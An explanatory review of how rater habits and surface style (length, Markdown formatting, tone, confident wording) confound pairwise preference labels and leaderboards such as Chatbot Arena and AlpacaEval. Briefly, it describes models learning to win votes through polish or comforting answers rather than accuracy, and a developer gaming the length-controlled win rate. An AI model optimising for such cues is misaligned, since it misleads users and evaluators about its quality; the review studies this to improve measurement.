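# Annotator Habits and Surface Style as Confounds in Pairwise Preference Data for Language Models

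## Pairwise preference labels and what can confound them

A pairwise preference label records which of two responses to the same prompt a person chose. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use these labels to train models to give the kind of response people pick and to rank finished models. The raters who give the labels may be paid contractors or volunteers who vote on a public website.

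The best-known training method of this kind is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to produce answers that score highly under a second model fitted to the raters' choices. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, places it within post-training, the steps that turn a raw language model into a usable assistant. Post-training also includes imitation of example answers and, more recently, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. Preference labels matter most where no answer key exists, and Lambert writes that models mostly learn style and subtle, hard-to-quantify preferences from them.

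Style is an awkward confound because it is part of what developers want preference labels to teach. It becomes a problem when a developer wants to measure something else, such as accuracy, and ends up measuring polish.

### From one choice to a trained model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the steps used to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Lambert still teaches RLHF through the same basic sequence. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The resulting model then produced several different responses to each prompt through sampling, in which a language model chooses its words partly at random. A contractor ranked between four and nine responses at a time, and the researchers broke each ranking into all its pairs,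 so a ranking of four gave six comparisons and a ranking of nine gave 36.

Each pair typically enters training as one "chosen" and one "rejected" response. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) points out that this discards the strength of the preference, so a narrow call and an obvious one look identical. It also leaves out the rater's reason.

The researchers next trained a reward model, which is a language model altered to output a numerical score for a response to a given prompt. They adjusted it until chosen responses tended to score above rejected ones. Finally, the language model answered new prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty kept the language model close to its starting point, because the reward model only approximates human judgment.

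Raters don't judge the individual answers in that last step. The language model learns to produce more of whatever features earned high scores, and training can amplify a bias in the labels as well as reproduce it. Some newer methods skip the separate reward model and train directly on the chosen and rejected responses, but they depend on the same labels.

### The Bradley-Terry model

To get from choices to scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and has a long history in the ranking of sports teams:

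P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

The left side is the probability that a rater picks response A over response B. On the right, r_A and r_B are the two responses' scores, given the prompt. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give A a 50% chance of being picked, a lead of 1 gives it 73%, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%.

The difference r_A − r_B is also the log-odds of A winning, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of A's probability of winning to its probability of losing. Log-odds are convenient because separate influences on a choice can be added together. Predictions depend only on this difference, so adding ten points to every score would change none of them, which is why Ouyang and colleagues had to set the zero point by hand. For each pair, the fitting procedure minimises −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), which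 shrinks as the chosen response's lead grows.

Raters differ, and *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one set of assumptions about that variation that leads to the formula. Every response has a fixed true value, which each rater perceives with a personal bias added. The difference between a rater's biases towards the two responses is an independent random draw from the same bell-shaped distribution, centred on zero, for every prompt and every pair.

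Because this distribution has a mean of zero, it cannot represent a preference for bullet points that most raters share. The fitting procedure therefore includes that preference in the responses' scores, as if it were part of their value, instead of attributing it to the raters.

Reward models can also pick up confounds because their training data are sparse. Public leaderboards have many votes for each model. Sun and colleagues cite one that compared 130 language models using more than 1.7 million votes, an average of over 26,000 matches per model. In a reward model's training set, a single response usually appears in just one comparison, so the model has to predict scores from features of the text that tend to go with winning across many prompts. Length and formatting can be such features. A leaderboard with many votes can still be confounded if one model's responses are always more polished.

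### Confounds, random error and disagreement

The target dimension is the quality the developer wants the labels to measure, such as factual accuracy. A confound is anything else that systematically affects the labels and can be mistaken for the target dimension. Whether a feature is a confound depends on the target. A warm tone confounds labels meant to measure accuracy, but it is part of the target if the developer wants to measure emotional support.

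A developer has to define what preference labels are meant to measure before anyone can look for confounds. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, argue that labelling is measurement in the social-science sense, in which a team defines a concept, builds an instrument for it, applies the instrument and checks the results. The instruction to "pick the better response" doesn't define "better", so each rater has to supply a definition.

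Unlike confounds, random errors don't favour any type of response. A tired rater might click the wrong button or misread a sentence, for example. These mistakes add noise to the labels, but their effect shrinks as more labels are collected.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) gives a simple formula for how a shift in some raters' choices affects the whole dataset. If a share f of the labels comes from raters whose probability of choosing a certain type of response has shifted by δ, the overall probability shifts by f × δ. For example, if 20% of labels carry a shift of 15 percentage points, the overall probability shifts by 3 points, regardless of the dataset's size. This is true even if the raters don't influence one another. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk focus on stress among raters, a hypothesis they have not yet tested, but the formula applies to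 a shift from any cause.

Two raters can understand a question the same way and still prefer different answers without either making a mistake. For example, one may prefer frank advice about a dangerous hobby while the other prefers caution. Averaging their votes measures how many raters hold each value. Harvey and colleagues call this kind of disagreement subjectivity and distinguish it from error, where a rater did not follow the instructions, and from ambiguity, where the instructions did not settle the matter. The labels can look the same in all three cases, but the fixes differ; retraining raters, for example, will not fix an ambiguous instruction.

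An ambiguous criterion can also make raters appear to disagree about values when they are answering different questions. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "helpful", which one rater may read as informative, another as emotionally supportive and another as actionable. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that when raters share an understanding of the criterion, hold stable views and use an interface that does not distort their answers, disagreement is mostly random error and averaging recovers the signal. They accept that many comparisons plausibly meet these conditions, particularly those where one response is clearly better. But raters' views can also be unstable. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) found that raters did not notice when their recorded preferences had been swapped.

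Three kinds of confound matter most for preference data.

Surface style covers features of presentation that can change without changing the content, such as length, lists, bold type, emojis and confident wording. Lambert gives two answers to a question about sleeping better. One is a plain sentence about regular bedtimes, caffeine and a dark, quiet bedroom, and the other has headings, a numbered list and bold type. A rater who picks the formatted answer may be rewarding its layout, but may also have a good reason, because it includes advice the plain one lacks, such as getting morning light. Pairs of answers from real models often differ in both style and content too.

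An annotator habit is a rater's consistent way of choosing between responses. Some raters may favour the first response when two seem close, or read "helpful" as "detailed". How much a habit distorts the results depends partly on the design of the task. If the developer shuffles the order of the responses, a preference for the first one only adds noise to a comparison of two models. If one model's responses always come first, the same preference confounds the comparison in that model's favour.

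Immediate approval is a rater's judgment on reading a response, before its consequences are known. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that a health assistant could learn to say what patients find comforting in the moment instead of what helps them over time. A patient might sincerely approve of such a response and change their mind a month later.

### A worked example

Some invented numbers show why a confound is harder to get rid of than noise. Let the log-odds of A winning be

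1.0 × (quality difference) + 0.5 × (style difference)

where both differences are A's value minus B's. Suppose A is worse than B by 0.4 on the target dimension but more polished by 1. Its log-odds are −0.4 + 0.5 = 0.1, and it wins 52.5% of comparisons. If raters ignored style, the log-odds would be −0.4 and A would win 40.1%.

If we randomly flip 20% of the labels from the raters who ignore style, A keeps 80% of its 40.1% and gains 20% of B's 59.9%, for a total of 44.1%. The labels are noisier, but B still wins. Random flipping at any rate below half moves the result towards 50% without crossing it.

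The effect of polish on the overall win rate also depends on whether raters share a taste for it. Suppose half the raters like polish with a weight of 0.5 and the other half dislike it just as strongly. A then wins 52.5% of comparisons with one half and 28.9% with the other, or 40.7% overall, which is close to its win rate if nobody cared about style.

| Invented case | A's share of wins | Response that comes out ahead |
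|---|---|---|
| Raters judge quality alone | 40.1% | B, the better one |
| Quality alone, 20% of labels flipped at random | 44.1% | B |
| Half the raters like polish, half dislike it | 40.7% | B |
| All raters like polish | 52.5% | A, the worse one |

Buying more labels does not help in the last case. With 100 independent labels, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, so a 52.5% result is hard to distinguish from a tie. With 10,000, it is about half a point, so the developer can be confident that raters choose A more often, but it would still be a mistake to conclude that A is better on the target dimension.

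The effect of polish also depends on the size of the quality gap. If A were worse by 2 instead of 0.4, the same polish would raise its share only from 11.9% to 18.2%, and B would still win easily. In this simple model, a modest confound reverses close comparisons but not lopsided ones. Real raters may not apply fixed weights, and style may count for more on some prompts than on others.

### Agreement and validity

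Labels are usually checked by having several raters judge the same item and measuring how often they agree. Ouyang and colleagues reported that the contractors who supplied InstructGPT's training labels agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and that a separate group who supplied none agreed 77.3% of the time. The researchers called these rates quite high for such a complex task.

Agreement between raters is evidence that a measurement is reliable, meaning that it gives the same result when repeated. A measurement is valid if it captures the intended concept, and Harvey and colleagues stress that raters can agree while misreading the concept in the same way. Several of the ten researchers they interviewed knew that high agreement does not imply correct labels but still aimed for high agreement, often because outsiders expect to see it.

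A shared confound can even raise agreement. If A in the invented example is still worse by 0.4 but is more polished by 4, its log-odds rise to 1.6 and it wins 83% of comparisons. Two raters choosing independently would then agree 72% of the time, compared with 52% if both ignored style. The 72% rate is close to the InstructGPT figure, but this is not evidence that InstructGPT's labels had this fault. An agreement rate in the seventies is compatible with raters sharing either a sound judgment of quality or a preference for formatting.

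Testing with new raters also cannot rule out a bias that they share with the original raters. The separate group of contractors preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original group, which shows only that the result was not peculiar to the people who supplied the training labels. Ouyang and colleagues also acknowledged that their contractors were not the users who wrote the prompts and could misjudge what those users wanted. Asking one rater the same question twice can miss a bias too, because, as Ghafouri and colleagues observe, someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will look perfectly consistent.

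Testing the validity of preference labels requires evidence from outside the labels. A developer can check whether raters favor accurate responses by comparing their choices with independently verified facts. Researchers can isolate the effect of style with a counterfactual pair, two responses written to differ, as far as possible, in only one feature. If raters consistently choose a bulleted answer over an unbulleted one with the same content, the content cannot explain their preference.

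## Length, formatting and tone in winning responses

In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) found that winning responses were generally longer than losing ones across 14 commonly used preference datasets. They attribute this to annotators preferring detail.

The 14 datasets are not all independent, though, and not all of them record human preferences. Two are versions of the same collection, and at least one other pools several existing datasets. In a variant of an Anthropic dataset, the makers replaced chosen responses with text from GPT-4, so the length of those responses reflects how GPT-4 writes. Other datasets do record people's choices, such as the 19,578 comparisons from OpenAI's WebGPT project.

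In the data that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examined, chosen responses were on average less than 2% longer than rejected ones (956 versus 940 characters), and length alone could not separate them. By contrast, *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that winning responses in comparisons of clinical answers were systematically longer but no better on the criteria that matter for patient safety.

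These averages don't show how much length itself affects votes. If better models also write more, their long answers will win even when raters don't care about length. To separate the effect of length from that of quality, researchers need many votes on each model so they can compare how often it wins with the longer answer and how often it wins with the shorter one.

### Style control in Chatbot Arena

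Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a public website that by its own account began as a research project at UC Berkeley. A user types a prompt, reads responses from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. Arena then fits a Bradley-Terry model to the votes to score each language model.

In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, asked why GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude models so low. Their answer was a method called style control, which adds four features of the responses to the Bradley-Terry model:

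log-odds(A wins) = (β_A − β_B) + γ₁ × length + γ₂ × lists + γ₃ × headers + γ₄ × bold

Here β_A and β_B are the two models' scores, which stay the same across all their responses. Each style term is a difference between the two responses, and its coefficient γ is the weight that voters appear to give it. The fitting procedure estimates the β and γ values together. If long responses win more often whichever model writes them, γ₁ will be positive, and a model that usually writes long responses will get a lower β than it would without the style terms.

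Length is the number of tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process. The other three features are counts of elements in Markdown, typed symbols that a chat window displays as lists, headings and bold text.

Li and colleagues divide each difference by the total for the two responses:

(A's count − B's count) / (A's count + B's count)

A gap of 20 tokens matters more between short answers, because the normalised length difference is about 0.02 for responses of 520 and 500 tokens but 0.33 for responses of 40 and 20 tokens. A further normalisation puts the four features on a common scale so that their coefficients can be compared.

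The coefficients appear in LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, a copy of the same post on the site of the group that ran the leaderboard:

| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length has by far the largest coefficient in the regression. Formatting looks more important when length is left out, because heavily formatted responses also tend to be long. The coefficient for lists falls from 0.111 to 0.031 once length is included, while the coefficient for length barely changes when formatting is added.

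These modest coefficients were enough to rearrange the leaderboard. Of the 20 models in LMSYS's overall comparison, these five moved furthest:

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (April 2024 preview) | 11 | 16 | 21 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (1106 preview) | 16 | 14 | 8 | 11 |

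Claude 3 Opus gained far more from the formatting control than from the length control, which suggests that its plain layout had hurt it more than its brevity. Changes in rank can overstate changes in score, because models with statistically tied scores share a rank and a small change in score can move a model past a whole cluster. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from sixth to fourth overall and from second to a tie for first on a subset of hard prompts. LMSYS also described Llama 3.1 405B as rising substantially, but with both controls it stayed sixth overall and rose only from fourth to third on the hard prompts.

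### One comparison through the regression

Suppose model A's score is 0.20 below model B's, so A would win 45.0% of comparisons if style were equal. On one prompt, A writes 600 tokens with four lists, two headers and ten bold phrases. B writes 300 tokens with two lists, one header and five bold phrases. A's count is twice B's on all four features, so each raw difference is (2 − 1) / (2 + 1), or 0.33.

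LMSYS does not spell out the further normalisation. Let us assume that it divides each raw difference by its standard deviation, a measure of how much that difference typically varies between comparisons, and that the standard deviation is also 0.33 for every feature. Each normalised difference is then 1, and the published coefficients can simply be added up:

−0.20 + 0.249 + 0.031 + 0.024 + 0.019 = 0.123

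A's probability of winning is σ(0.123), or 53.1%. Style adds about eight percentage points, which makes the weaker model the favourite. Length contributes 0.249 of style's 0.323, and formatting contributes the other 0.074. If the two models had equal scores, the extra length alone would give A 56.2% of the votes, and the extra formatting alone would give it 51.8%.

The style-controlled leaderboard ranks the models by β, so it would place B above A by 0.20. Under the same regression, however, voters would probably pick A's response in this comparison.

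### Emojis and tone

In April 2025 the site, by then called LMArena, published *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, which added the number of emojis and the tone of the responses to the regression. To measure tone, the researchers had a Google model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, sort the chatbot's side of each conversation into one of five categories from very negative to very positive. They told it to ignore the user's messages and the subject matter.

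Arena reported that Grok 3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in rank after it controlled for length, Markdown, emojis and sentiment together, while the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose. A positive tone was still associated with winning when the regression included only emojis and sentiment. That smaller regression doesn't show whether cheerful responses also tend to be longer, but the regression that produced the rank changes included length.

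Arena also tallied wins by tone. Very positive responses beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral responses lost to every tone except negative. Very negative responses did surprisingly well, beating negative ones 65% of the time and neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some users ask the chatbot to make fun of them. A harsh answer to "Roast me" is what the user asked for, so its tone is part of what the vote should measure. Tone isn't part of the request when a rater prefers a cheerful explanation of a tax rule, but the tally combines both kinds of vote.

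### Scale's SEAL Showdown

A separate leaderboard from Scale AI, a data-labelling company, shows similar patterns with different users. The *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes an app in which people chat with a model of their choice and occasionally receive a second response from another model. They can prefer either response or call both good or both bad. Most prompts are conversational, while 12.4% involve coding and 4.0% involve reasoning. About 60% of participants had voted three times or fewer.

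The response on the left won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens (well over a thousand words) shorter than the one on the right, and 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer. The figures don't add up to 100% because some comparisons end in ties. They are raw win rates, so they include any advantage that verbose models have for other reasons.

For its ranking, Scale adds differences in token count, number of Markdown elements and loading time to the Bradley-Terry model. It also adds a term for whether a response comes from the model the user was already talking to. In the fitted model, winning is associated with longer responses, richer formatting and, less predictably, longer waits. Scale suggests that users may take a delay as a sign of careful thought, but notes that an unmeasured difference between the responses could also explain the association. *compar:IA* (2026), a paper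 on the French government's public arena, raises the opposite possibility, that slow responses put users off regardless of their content.

Controlling for length alone moved Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from first to fourth and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth. Both models often write long responses. Controlling for formatting alone raised OpenAI's o3 from ninth to fifth, but applying all three controls together returned it to ninth.

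The case of o3 is a good argument for style control. Scale found that o3 and o4-mini did not consistently use Markdown when called through OpenAI's API, and it showed users the raw output instead of asking the models to format it. Some users may therefore have voted against the models because of missing formatting, which a developer could fix with one line of instructions. A leaderboard meant to compare models' knowledge or reasoning should not penalize them for this.

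### How Arena uses style control now

Arena still uses style control. It uses the Bradley-Terry model for this, which it chose partly because features are easy to add, according to its *FAQ*. Its open-source ranking software, *Arena-Rank*, includes a worked example of the style-controlled leaderboard. Arena also publishes a dataset of style-controlled text rankings. After andreferretti pointed out in *Text style control is out of sync* that Gemini 3.5 Flash was missing, a maintainer updated the data by hand.

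Arena appears to apply style control by default to ordinary chat, but not to every task. In August 2025, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* recorded that the web search leaderboard would default to ordinary Bradley-Terry scores because style had different effects there. The 2024 coefficients therefore cannot be applied to other tasks, and they may not describe today's chat votes either, since the models and users have changed.

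Arena now uses the same technique to control for confounds other than style. Since March 2026 it has turned 10% of sessions in which users chat directly with a model into comparisons between two other models. In votes on these comparisons, Arena found a bias towards the response on the left and an advantage for models made by the same company as the model in the earlier conversation. In May 2026 it added a term for each effect to the regressions for its text, vision, search and document leaderboards.

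### Who would win at equal length?

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) uses a regression with a length term to estimate what a model's win rate would be if its outputs were the same length as the baseline's. This estimate is counterfactual, because nobody has seen those equal-length outputs.

AlpacaEval compares a model with a fixed baseline model on 805 instructions. The judge is also a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, so its results are about automated preferences and not human ones. Dubois and colleagues fit a regression to the judge's choices with three terms:

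log-odds(model wins) = model term + φ × tanh(length difference / its standard deviation) + instruction term

The model term captures the model's overall quality, and the instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder than others. The tanh function levels off at −1 and 1, so the thousandth extra word counts for less than the hundredth. The counterfactual win rate is the average predicted win rate over all the instructions, with the length term set to zero and the other terms unchanged.

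"Length-Controlled AlpacaEval" tested how verbosity affects win rates by asking the same models to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. GPT-4 Turbo's ordinary outputs are the baseline, so they score 50% by definition. Its uncorrected win rate was 22.9% when it was concise and 64.3% when it was verbose. Length control narrowed that range to 41.9–51.6%. It also generally raised the ranking of older GPT-4 models and Claude models, which wrote shorter responses than the baseline, and one version of GPT-4 gained 20 places.

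Length control also brought AlpacaEval's ranking of 38 models closer to Chatbot Arena's, raising the rank correlation from 0.94 to 0.98, where 1 would mean identical order. The evidence for an improvement is suggestive (p = 0.07). A closer match does not show that the corrected ranking is free of length bias, because Arena's voters favoured long responses too, which is why Dubois and colleagues call Arena a silver standard. It may mean only that GPT-4 Turbo had been giving length more weight than people did.

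### When controlling for length removes quality

An answer can be longer because it repeats itself or because it includes a step that the other one missed. The regressions above all measure only length, so they can't separate these two cases. LMSYS acknowledged this problem, noting for example that on a reasoning question, working through the steps can make a response both longer and more likely to be right.

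Dubois and colleagues treat length as a mediator between a model's identity and the judge's vote. A model can win because it writes long responses and the judge prefers them. If the extra length adds nothing useful, controlling for length removes a confound. If the model wins because its responses contain more useful content, their length is partly a by-product of their quality, and controlling for length also removes some of the effect of quality.

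A hypothetical example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose raters reward useful content and don't care about padding, and each extra unit of useful content adds 1 to the log-odds of winning. Each unit of useful content or padding makes a response one unit longer, and the two vary independently and by equal amounts across responses. On average, half of any extra length is then useful content, so the fitted coefficient for length is about 0.5, even though no rater cares about length.

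Two more models in this example write responses one unit longer than their rivals'. One uses the extra unit for useful content and has a true advantage of 1, but length control subtracts 0.5 and so halves its advantage. The other uses it for padding and has no true advantage, but length control still corrects for a reward the raters never gave, which leaves the model with a score of about −0.5.

A model's developer could exploit the length correction. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's outputs to a few characters, except for the few that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The uncorrected win rate was 3.7%. A simple version of length control raised it to 25.9%, because the regression attributed the failures to shortness and then removed the effect of shortness. Adding a penalty that keeps the length coefficient small lowered the figure to 12.2%, still more than three times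 the uncorrected rate.

Hu and colleagues studied less extreme cases. They asked three models to be concise, to be detailed, or to be detailed, relevant and logical (the "quality enhancement" prompt). Twenty-five technology workers who know language models well then compared the responses with AlpacaEval's usual reference answers, written by GPT-4. In a second round, they compared each response with a GPT-4 answer in the same 200-word length band, such as 200 to 400 words.

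| Model and prompt | People, usual reference | GPT-4 judge, length-controlled | People, reference of similar length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, concise | 10.8% | 35.2% | 29.6% |
| GPT-4, detailed | 61.6% | 54.1% | 56.0% |
| GPT-4, quality enhancement | 66.7% | 49.4% | 58.9% |
| Llama 3 70B, concise | 5.7% | 25.7% | 7.2% |
| Llama 3 70B, detailed | 46.1% | 38.6% | 42.0% |
| Llama 3 70B, quality enhancement | 53.5% | 42.6% | 51.6% |
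| Qwen1.5 72B, concise | 9.2% | 31.0% | 8.6% |
| Qwen1.5 72B, detailed | 45.5% | 38.5% | 40.0% |
| Qwen1.5 72B, quality enhancement | 46.6% | 40.6% | 43.2% |

Hu and colleagues compare the first two columns and conclude that length control is unreliable because its win rates differ so much from people's choices. That is a little unfair, since a length-controlled win rate is supposed to differ from the ordinary one. The last column is a better test because it reports people's judgments of responses that were roughly equal in length.

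Length control still looks too strong by that test. Its estimates are higher than the human figures for all three concise prompts and lower for the other six, as expected if it removes some of the effect of quality along with the effect of length. The errors are small for the "detailed" prompts (one to four percentage points) but large for the concise answers from Llama and Qwen. Using GPT-4 as the judge is unlikely to explain the gap, because its win rates were within about 1.2 points of the human ones in the length-matched comparisons.

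However, the length matching was loose. A concise 60-word answer could be compared with a 180-word reference and still be at a disadvantage, which would make the human figures for concise answers too low. The matched references were also different texts from the usual ones and may have been better or worse for reasons unrelated to length.

Other experiments by Hu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4, at least, does not reward length for its own sake. When they repeated an answer three times, the repeated version lost to the single copy more often than it won. They also had GPT-4 write answers in different length bands and compared these with its usual answers. Answers averaging 355 words won 47% of the time, those averaging 708 words won 71%, and those averaging 913 words won 67%. A length term that only increases cannot fit that final drop. With length control, the longest answers won 36% of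 the time, although the same model had written all of the answers.

Loading time raises the same difficulty in SEAL Showdown. Some versions of Claude spend extra computation "thinking" before they answer, which makes them slower. Scale found that thinking helped on harder prompts. Controlling for loading time alone moved the thinking version of Claude Opus 4.1 from second place to seventh. This drop corrects a confound if users were simply impressed by the wait, but if the extra computation produced better answers, the control removed some of the benefit of thinking.

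Whether to control for length depends on what the developer wants to measure and why the responses differ in length. The control makes sense if the developer is measuring accuracy and one model restates the question before every answer, but not if the developer is measuring how complete an explanation is, because a complete explanation usually takes more words. If the data contains both padded responses and longer, more complete ones, the developer can report scores with and without the control, and read the responses if the scores differ widely.

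LMSYS planned randomised trials to separate the effects of padding and substance, because more votes would contain the same mixture of both. Counterfactual pairs are another way to separate them.

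## How wording changes raters' judgments of accuracy

Style control treats style as a separate influence on a vote. For example, a rater may see that response A is less accurate but pick it anyway because they prefer its layout. Wording that makes A seem more accurate than it is poses a harder problem. Telling raters to judge only accuracy doesn't solve it, because the wording has already changed how accurate they think A is.

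In the earlier invented example, A was worse than B by 0.4 and more polished by 1, and polish had a weight of 0.5. Suppose the developer persuades raters to give accuracy twice as much weight. If polish is a separate influence, A's log-odds become 2 × (−0.4) + 0.5 = −0.3, and its share of wins falls from 52.5% to 42.6%. If polish raises A's perceived accuracy, the log-odds become 2 × (−0.4 + 0.5) = 0.2, and raters choose the worse response more often than before, 55.0% of the time.

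The halo effect is the tendency for an impression of one quality to influence judgments of another. For example, a rater who finds a response fluent may conclude that it is also correct. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (2024) cites older psychological work on this effect and on how ease of reading affects judgments of truth. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) notes that raters' scores on separate criteria tend to be correlated, which suggests that raters struggle to tell good content from fluent writing. But the scores could also be correlated because better models write responses that are more fluent and more accurate.

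A better test changes one quality of a response and leaves its accuracy alone. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, did this by including responses that the same model had written to a different prompt. These were irrelevant to the request but no less likely to be true, and they told raters to judge factual accuracy regardless of the request. The raters marked these responses as less relevant, but also as containing more factual errors and more self-contradictions. They did not mark them as more repetitive, so they weren't simply marking every fault. Some raters may have misread the instructions and counted a mismatch with the prompt as a factual error. Hosking and colleagues suspect instead that an early bad impression influenced the later answers.

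### The argument from uncheckable claims

Hosking and colleagues argue that raters look for shortcuts and lean on superficial properties more than on those that take effort to check. Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. Raters cannot check every claim in the responses they compare.
2. When they don't check, they judge accuracy from cues such as a confident tone, technical vocabulary or citations.
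3. These cues can change while the truth of the claims stays the same.
4. Preference labels can therefore reward the cue instead of the accuracy.

Wording can distort raters' judgments of accuracy. How much it distorts a dataset depends on how often raters check the facts, how strongly cues in the wording sway them, and how weakly those cues track accuracy.

There is good evidence that checking claims is hard, even for specialists. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to verify claims in AI-written research reports, which answered questions the specialists had proposed from fields in which they had published. A quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers, and the specialists knew that their full payment depended on passing such tests. The specialists judged 60.8% of these test claims correctly. Four in five of the test claims contained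 a planted error, so the specialists must have misjudged at least about a quarter of the flawed claims, even if they also misjudged every sound one.

Their accuracy rose to 90.9% over four further rounds, in which AI agents proposed verdicts with evidence and the specialists decided whose case was stronger. Finding the evidence seems to have been a large part of the difficulty. Research reports are an extreme case, though, because a single claim can take hours to verify. Most chatbot answers are easier to check.

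Ordinary raters have less expertise and less time. Hosking and colleagues paid crowdworkers, people who do small tasks online, £0.60 to check a pair of responses for seven types of error. The median pay was over £13 an hour, which implies that a typical pair took less than three minutes. The crowdworkers had instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but they can't have looked up many in that time.

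Some raters hardly read the text. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), only 24% of crowdworkers passed an attention check that the researchers had meant to be simple and visible. Hosking's crowdworkers were much more attentive. They rated the misplaced responses below the other response in the pair more than 97% of the time, so carelessness is a poor explanation for the errors they missed.

### Assertive and cautious answers

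To test whether tone affects judgments of accuracy, Hosking and colleagues had five language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. A hidden instruction told the model to be cautious and uncertain, assertive and persuasive, simple, or complex and technical. A fifth version had no such instruction. The models produced 1,500 responses in total. One group of crowdworkers looked for errors, another gave overall scores from 1 to 5, and a third confirmed that the instructions had changed the tone as intended.

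The instructions could also have changed how many errors the responses actually contained, so the three researchers carefully checked 300 of the responses and treated their own judgments as the expert standard. The table gives the share of responses in which each group found a factual error, excluding responses that refused the request.

| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
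| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Use simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Use complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowdworkers found the most errors in cautious responses and the fewest in assertive ones, but experts found about twice as many errors in assertive responses as in cautious ones. Crowdworkers found errors at 57% of the experts' rate for cautious responses, 21% for responses without an instruction and 9% for assertive responses.

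The pattern was similar for inconsistency, where a response misrepresents something in the request. Crowdworkers found this in 8.5% of cautious responses and 2.6% of assertive ones, while the experts found it in 14.6% and 19.3%. Raters can often catch such an error by comparing the response with text on the screen, such as a summary with its article. So raters can miss errors in assertive responses even when they have the means to check, and a confident tone may make them less inclined to do so.

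Complex language had no comparable effect. Crowdworkers reported factual errors at nearly the same rate in simple and complex responses, although Hosking and colleagues had expected long words to make a writer seem knowledgeable.

The expert figures come from a small sample. The percentages are consistent with 14 errors in 57 assertive responses and 6 in 48 cautious ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance, so the evidence that the assertive responses were less accurate is weak. The evidence that crowdworkers missed more of the errors in assertive responses is somewhat stronger, because the gap between crowdworkers and experts was 17 percentage points larger for those responses than for cautious ones. The experts had also proposed the hypothesis, and they acknowledge that their judgments were not strictly unbiased.

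The way Hosking and colleagues combined the crowdworkers' answers probably exaggerates how many errors the workers missed. They used the most common answer for each response, usually out of four, so an error that only one worker in four noticed was recorded as no error. The cautious responses also tended to be shorter and to make fewer factual claims than the assertive ones, so the two were not true counterfactual pairs, and errors in the cautious responses may have been easier to spot.

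All the models in this experiment date from 2023 or earlier, including Llama 2 and Falcon. The nearest recent test is *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), in which people read a model's explanation of its reasoning and looked for flaws. They caught errors 40.5% of the time when the explanation sounded confident. Compared with a neutral tone, a confident one lowered the log-odds of noticing an error by 0.49, which would reduce a 50% chance to 38%. But it had no clear effect on how much people agreed with the answer or said they trusted it. Preference labels record only which response a rater chose, so it is uncertain how much this effect would change them.

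*When Should I Trust This?* (2026) separated expressed confidence from accuracy more cleanly. People judged correct and incorrect chatbot answers about gardening, maths and medicine. Correct and incorrect answers alike could carry a sign of high or low confidence, such as a label or a percentage. Perceived accuracy averaged 3.77 with high confidence and 3.62 with low confidence, and also 3.77 for correct answers and 3.62 for incorrect ones. Expressed confidence therefore affected ratings about as much as correctness did, but both effects were small, at about a sixth of a standard deviation.

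Neither of these newer studies asked people to choose between two responses. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) paired published scientific findings with a language model's rewordings of the same claims and asked people which text sounded more confident. Asking which text was more accurate, with the same pairs, would show directly whether confident wording makes people more likely to judge a text as accurate.

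### Factual errors against brevity and bad grammar

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) used a language model to produce answers with deliberate flaws, so they knew which answers were wrong. They then had crowdworkers, experts and language models compare the answers. Answers with factual errors received better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. The paper was formally published in 2025 but first posted in July 2023, and its results reflect the models and judges of that time.

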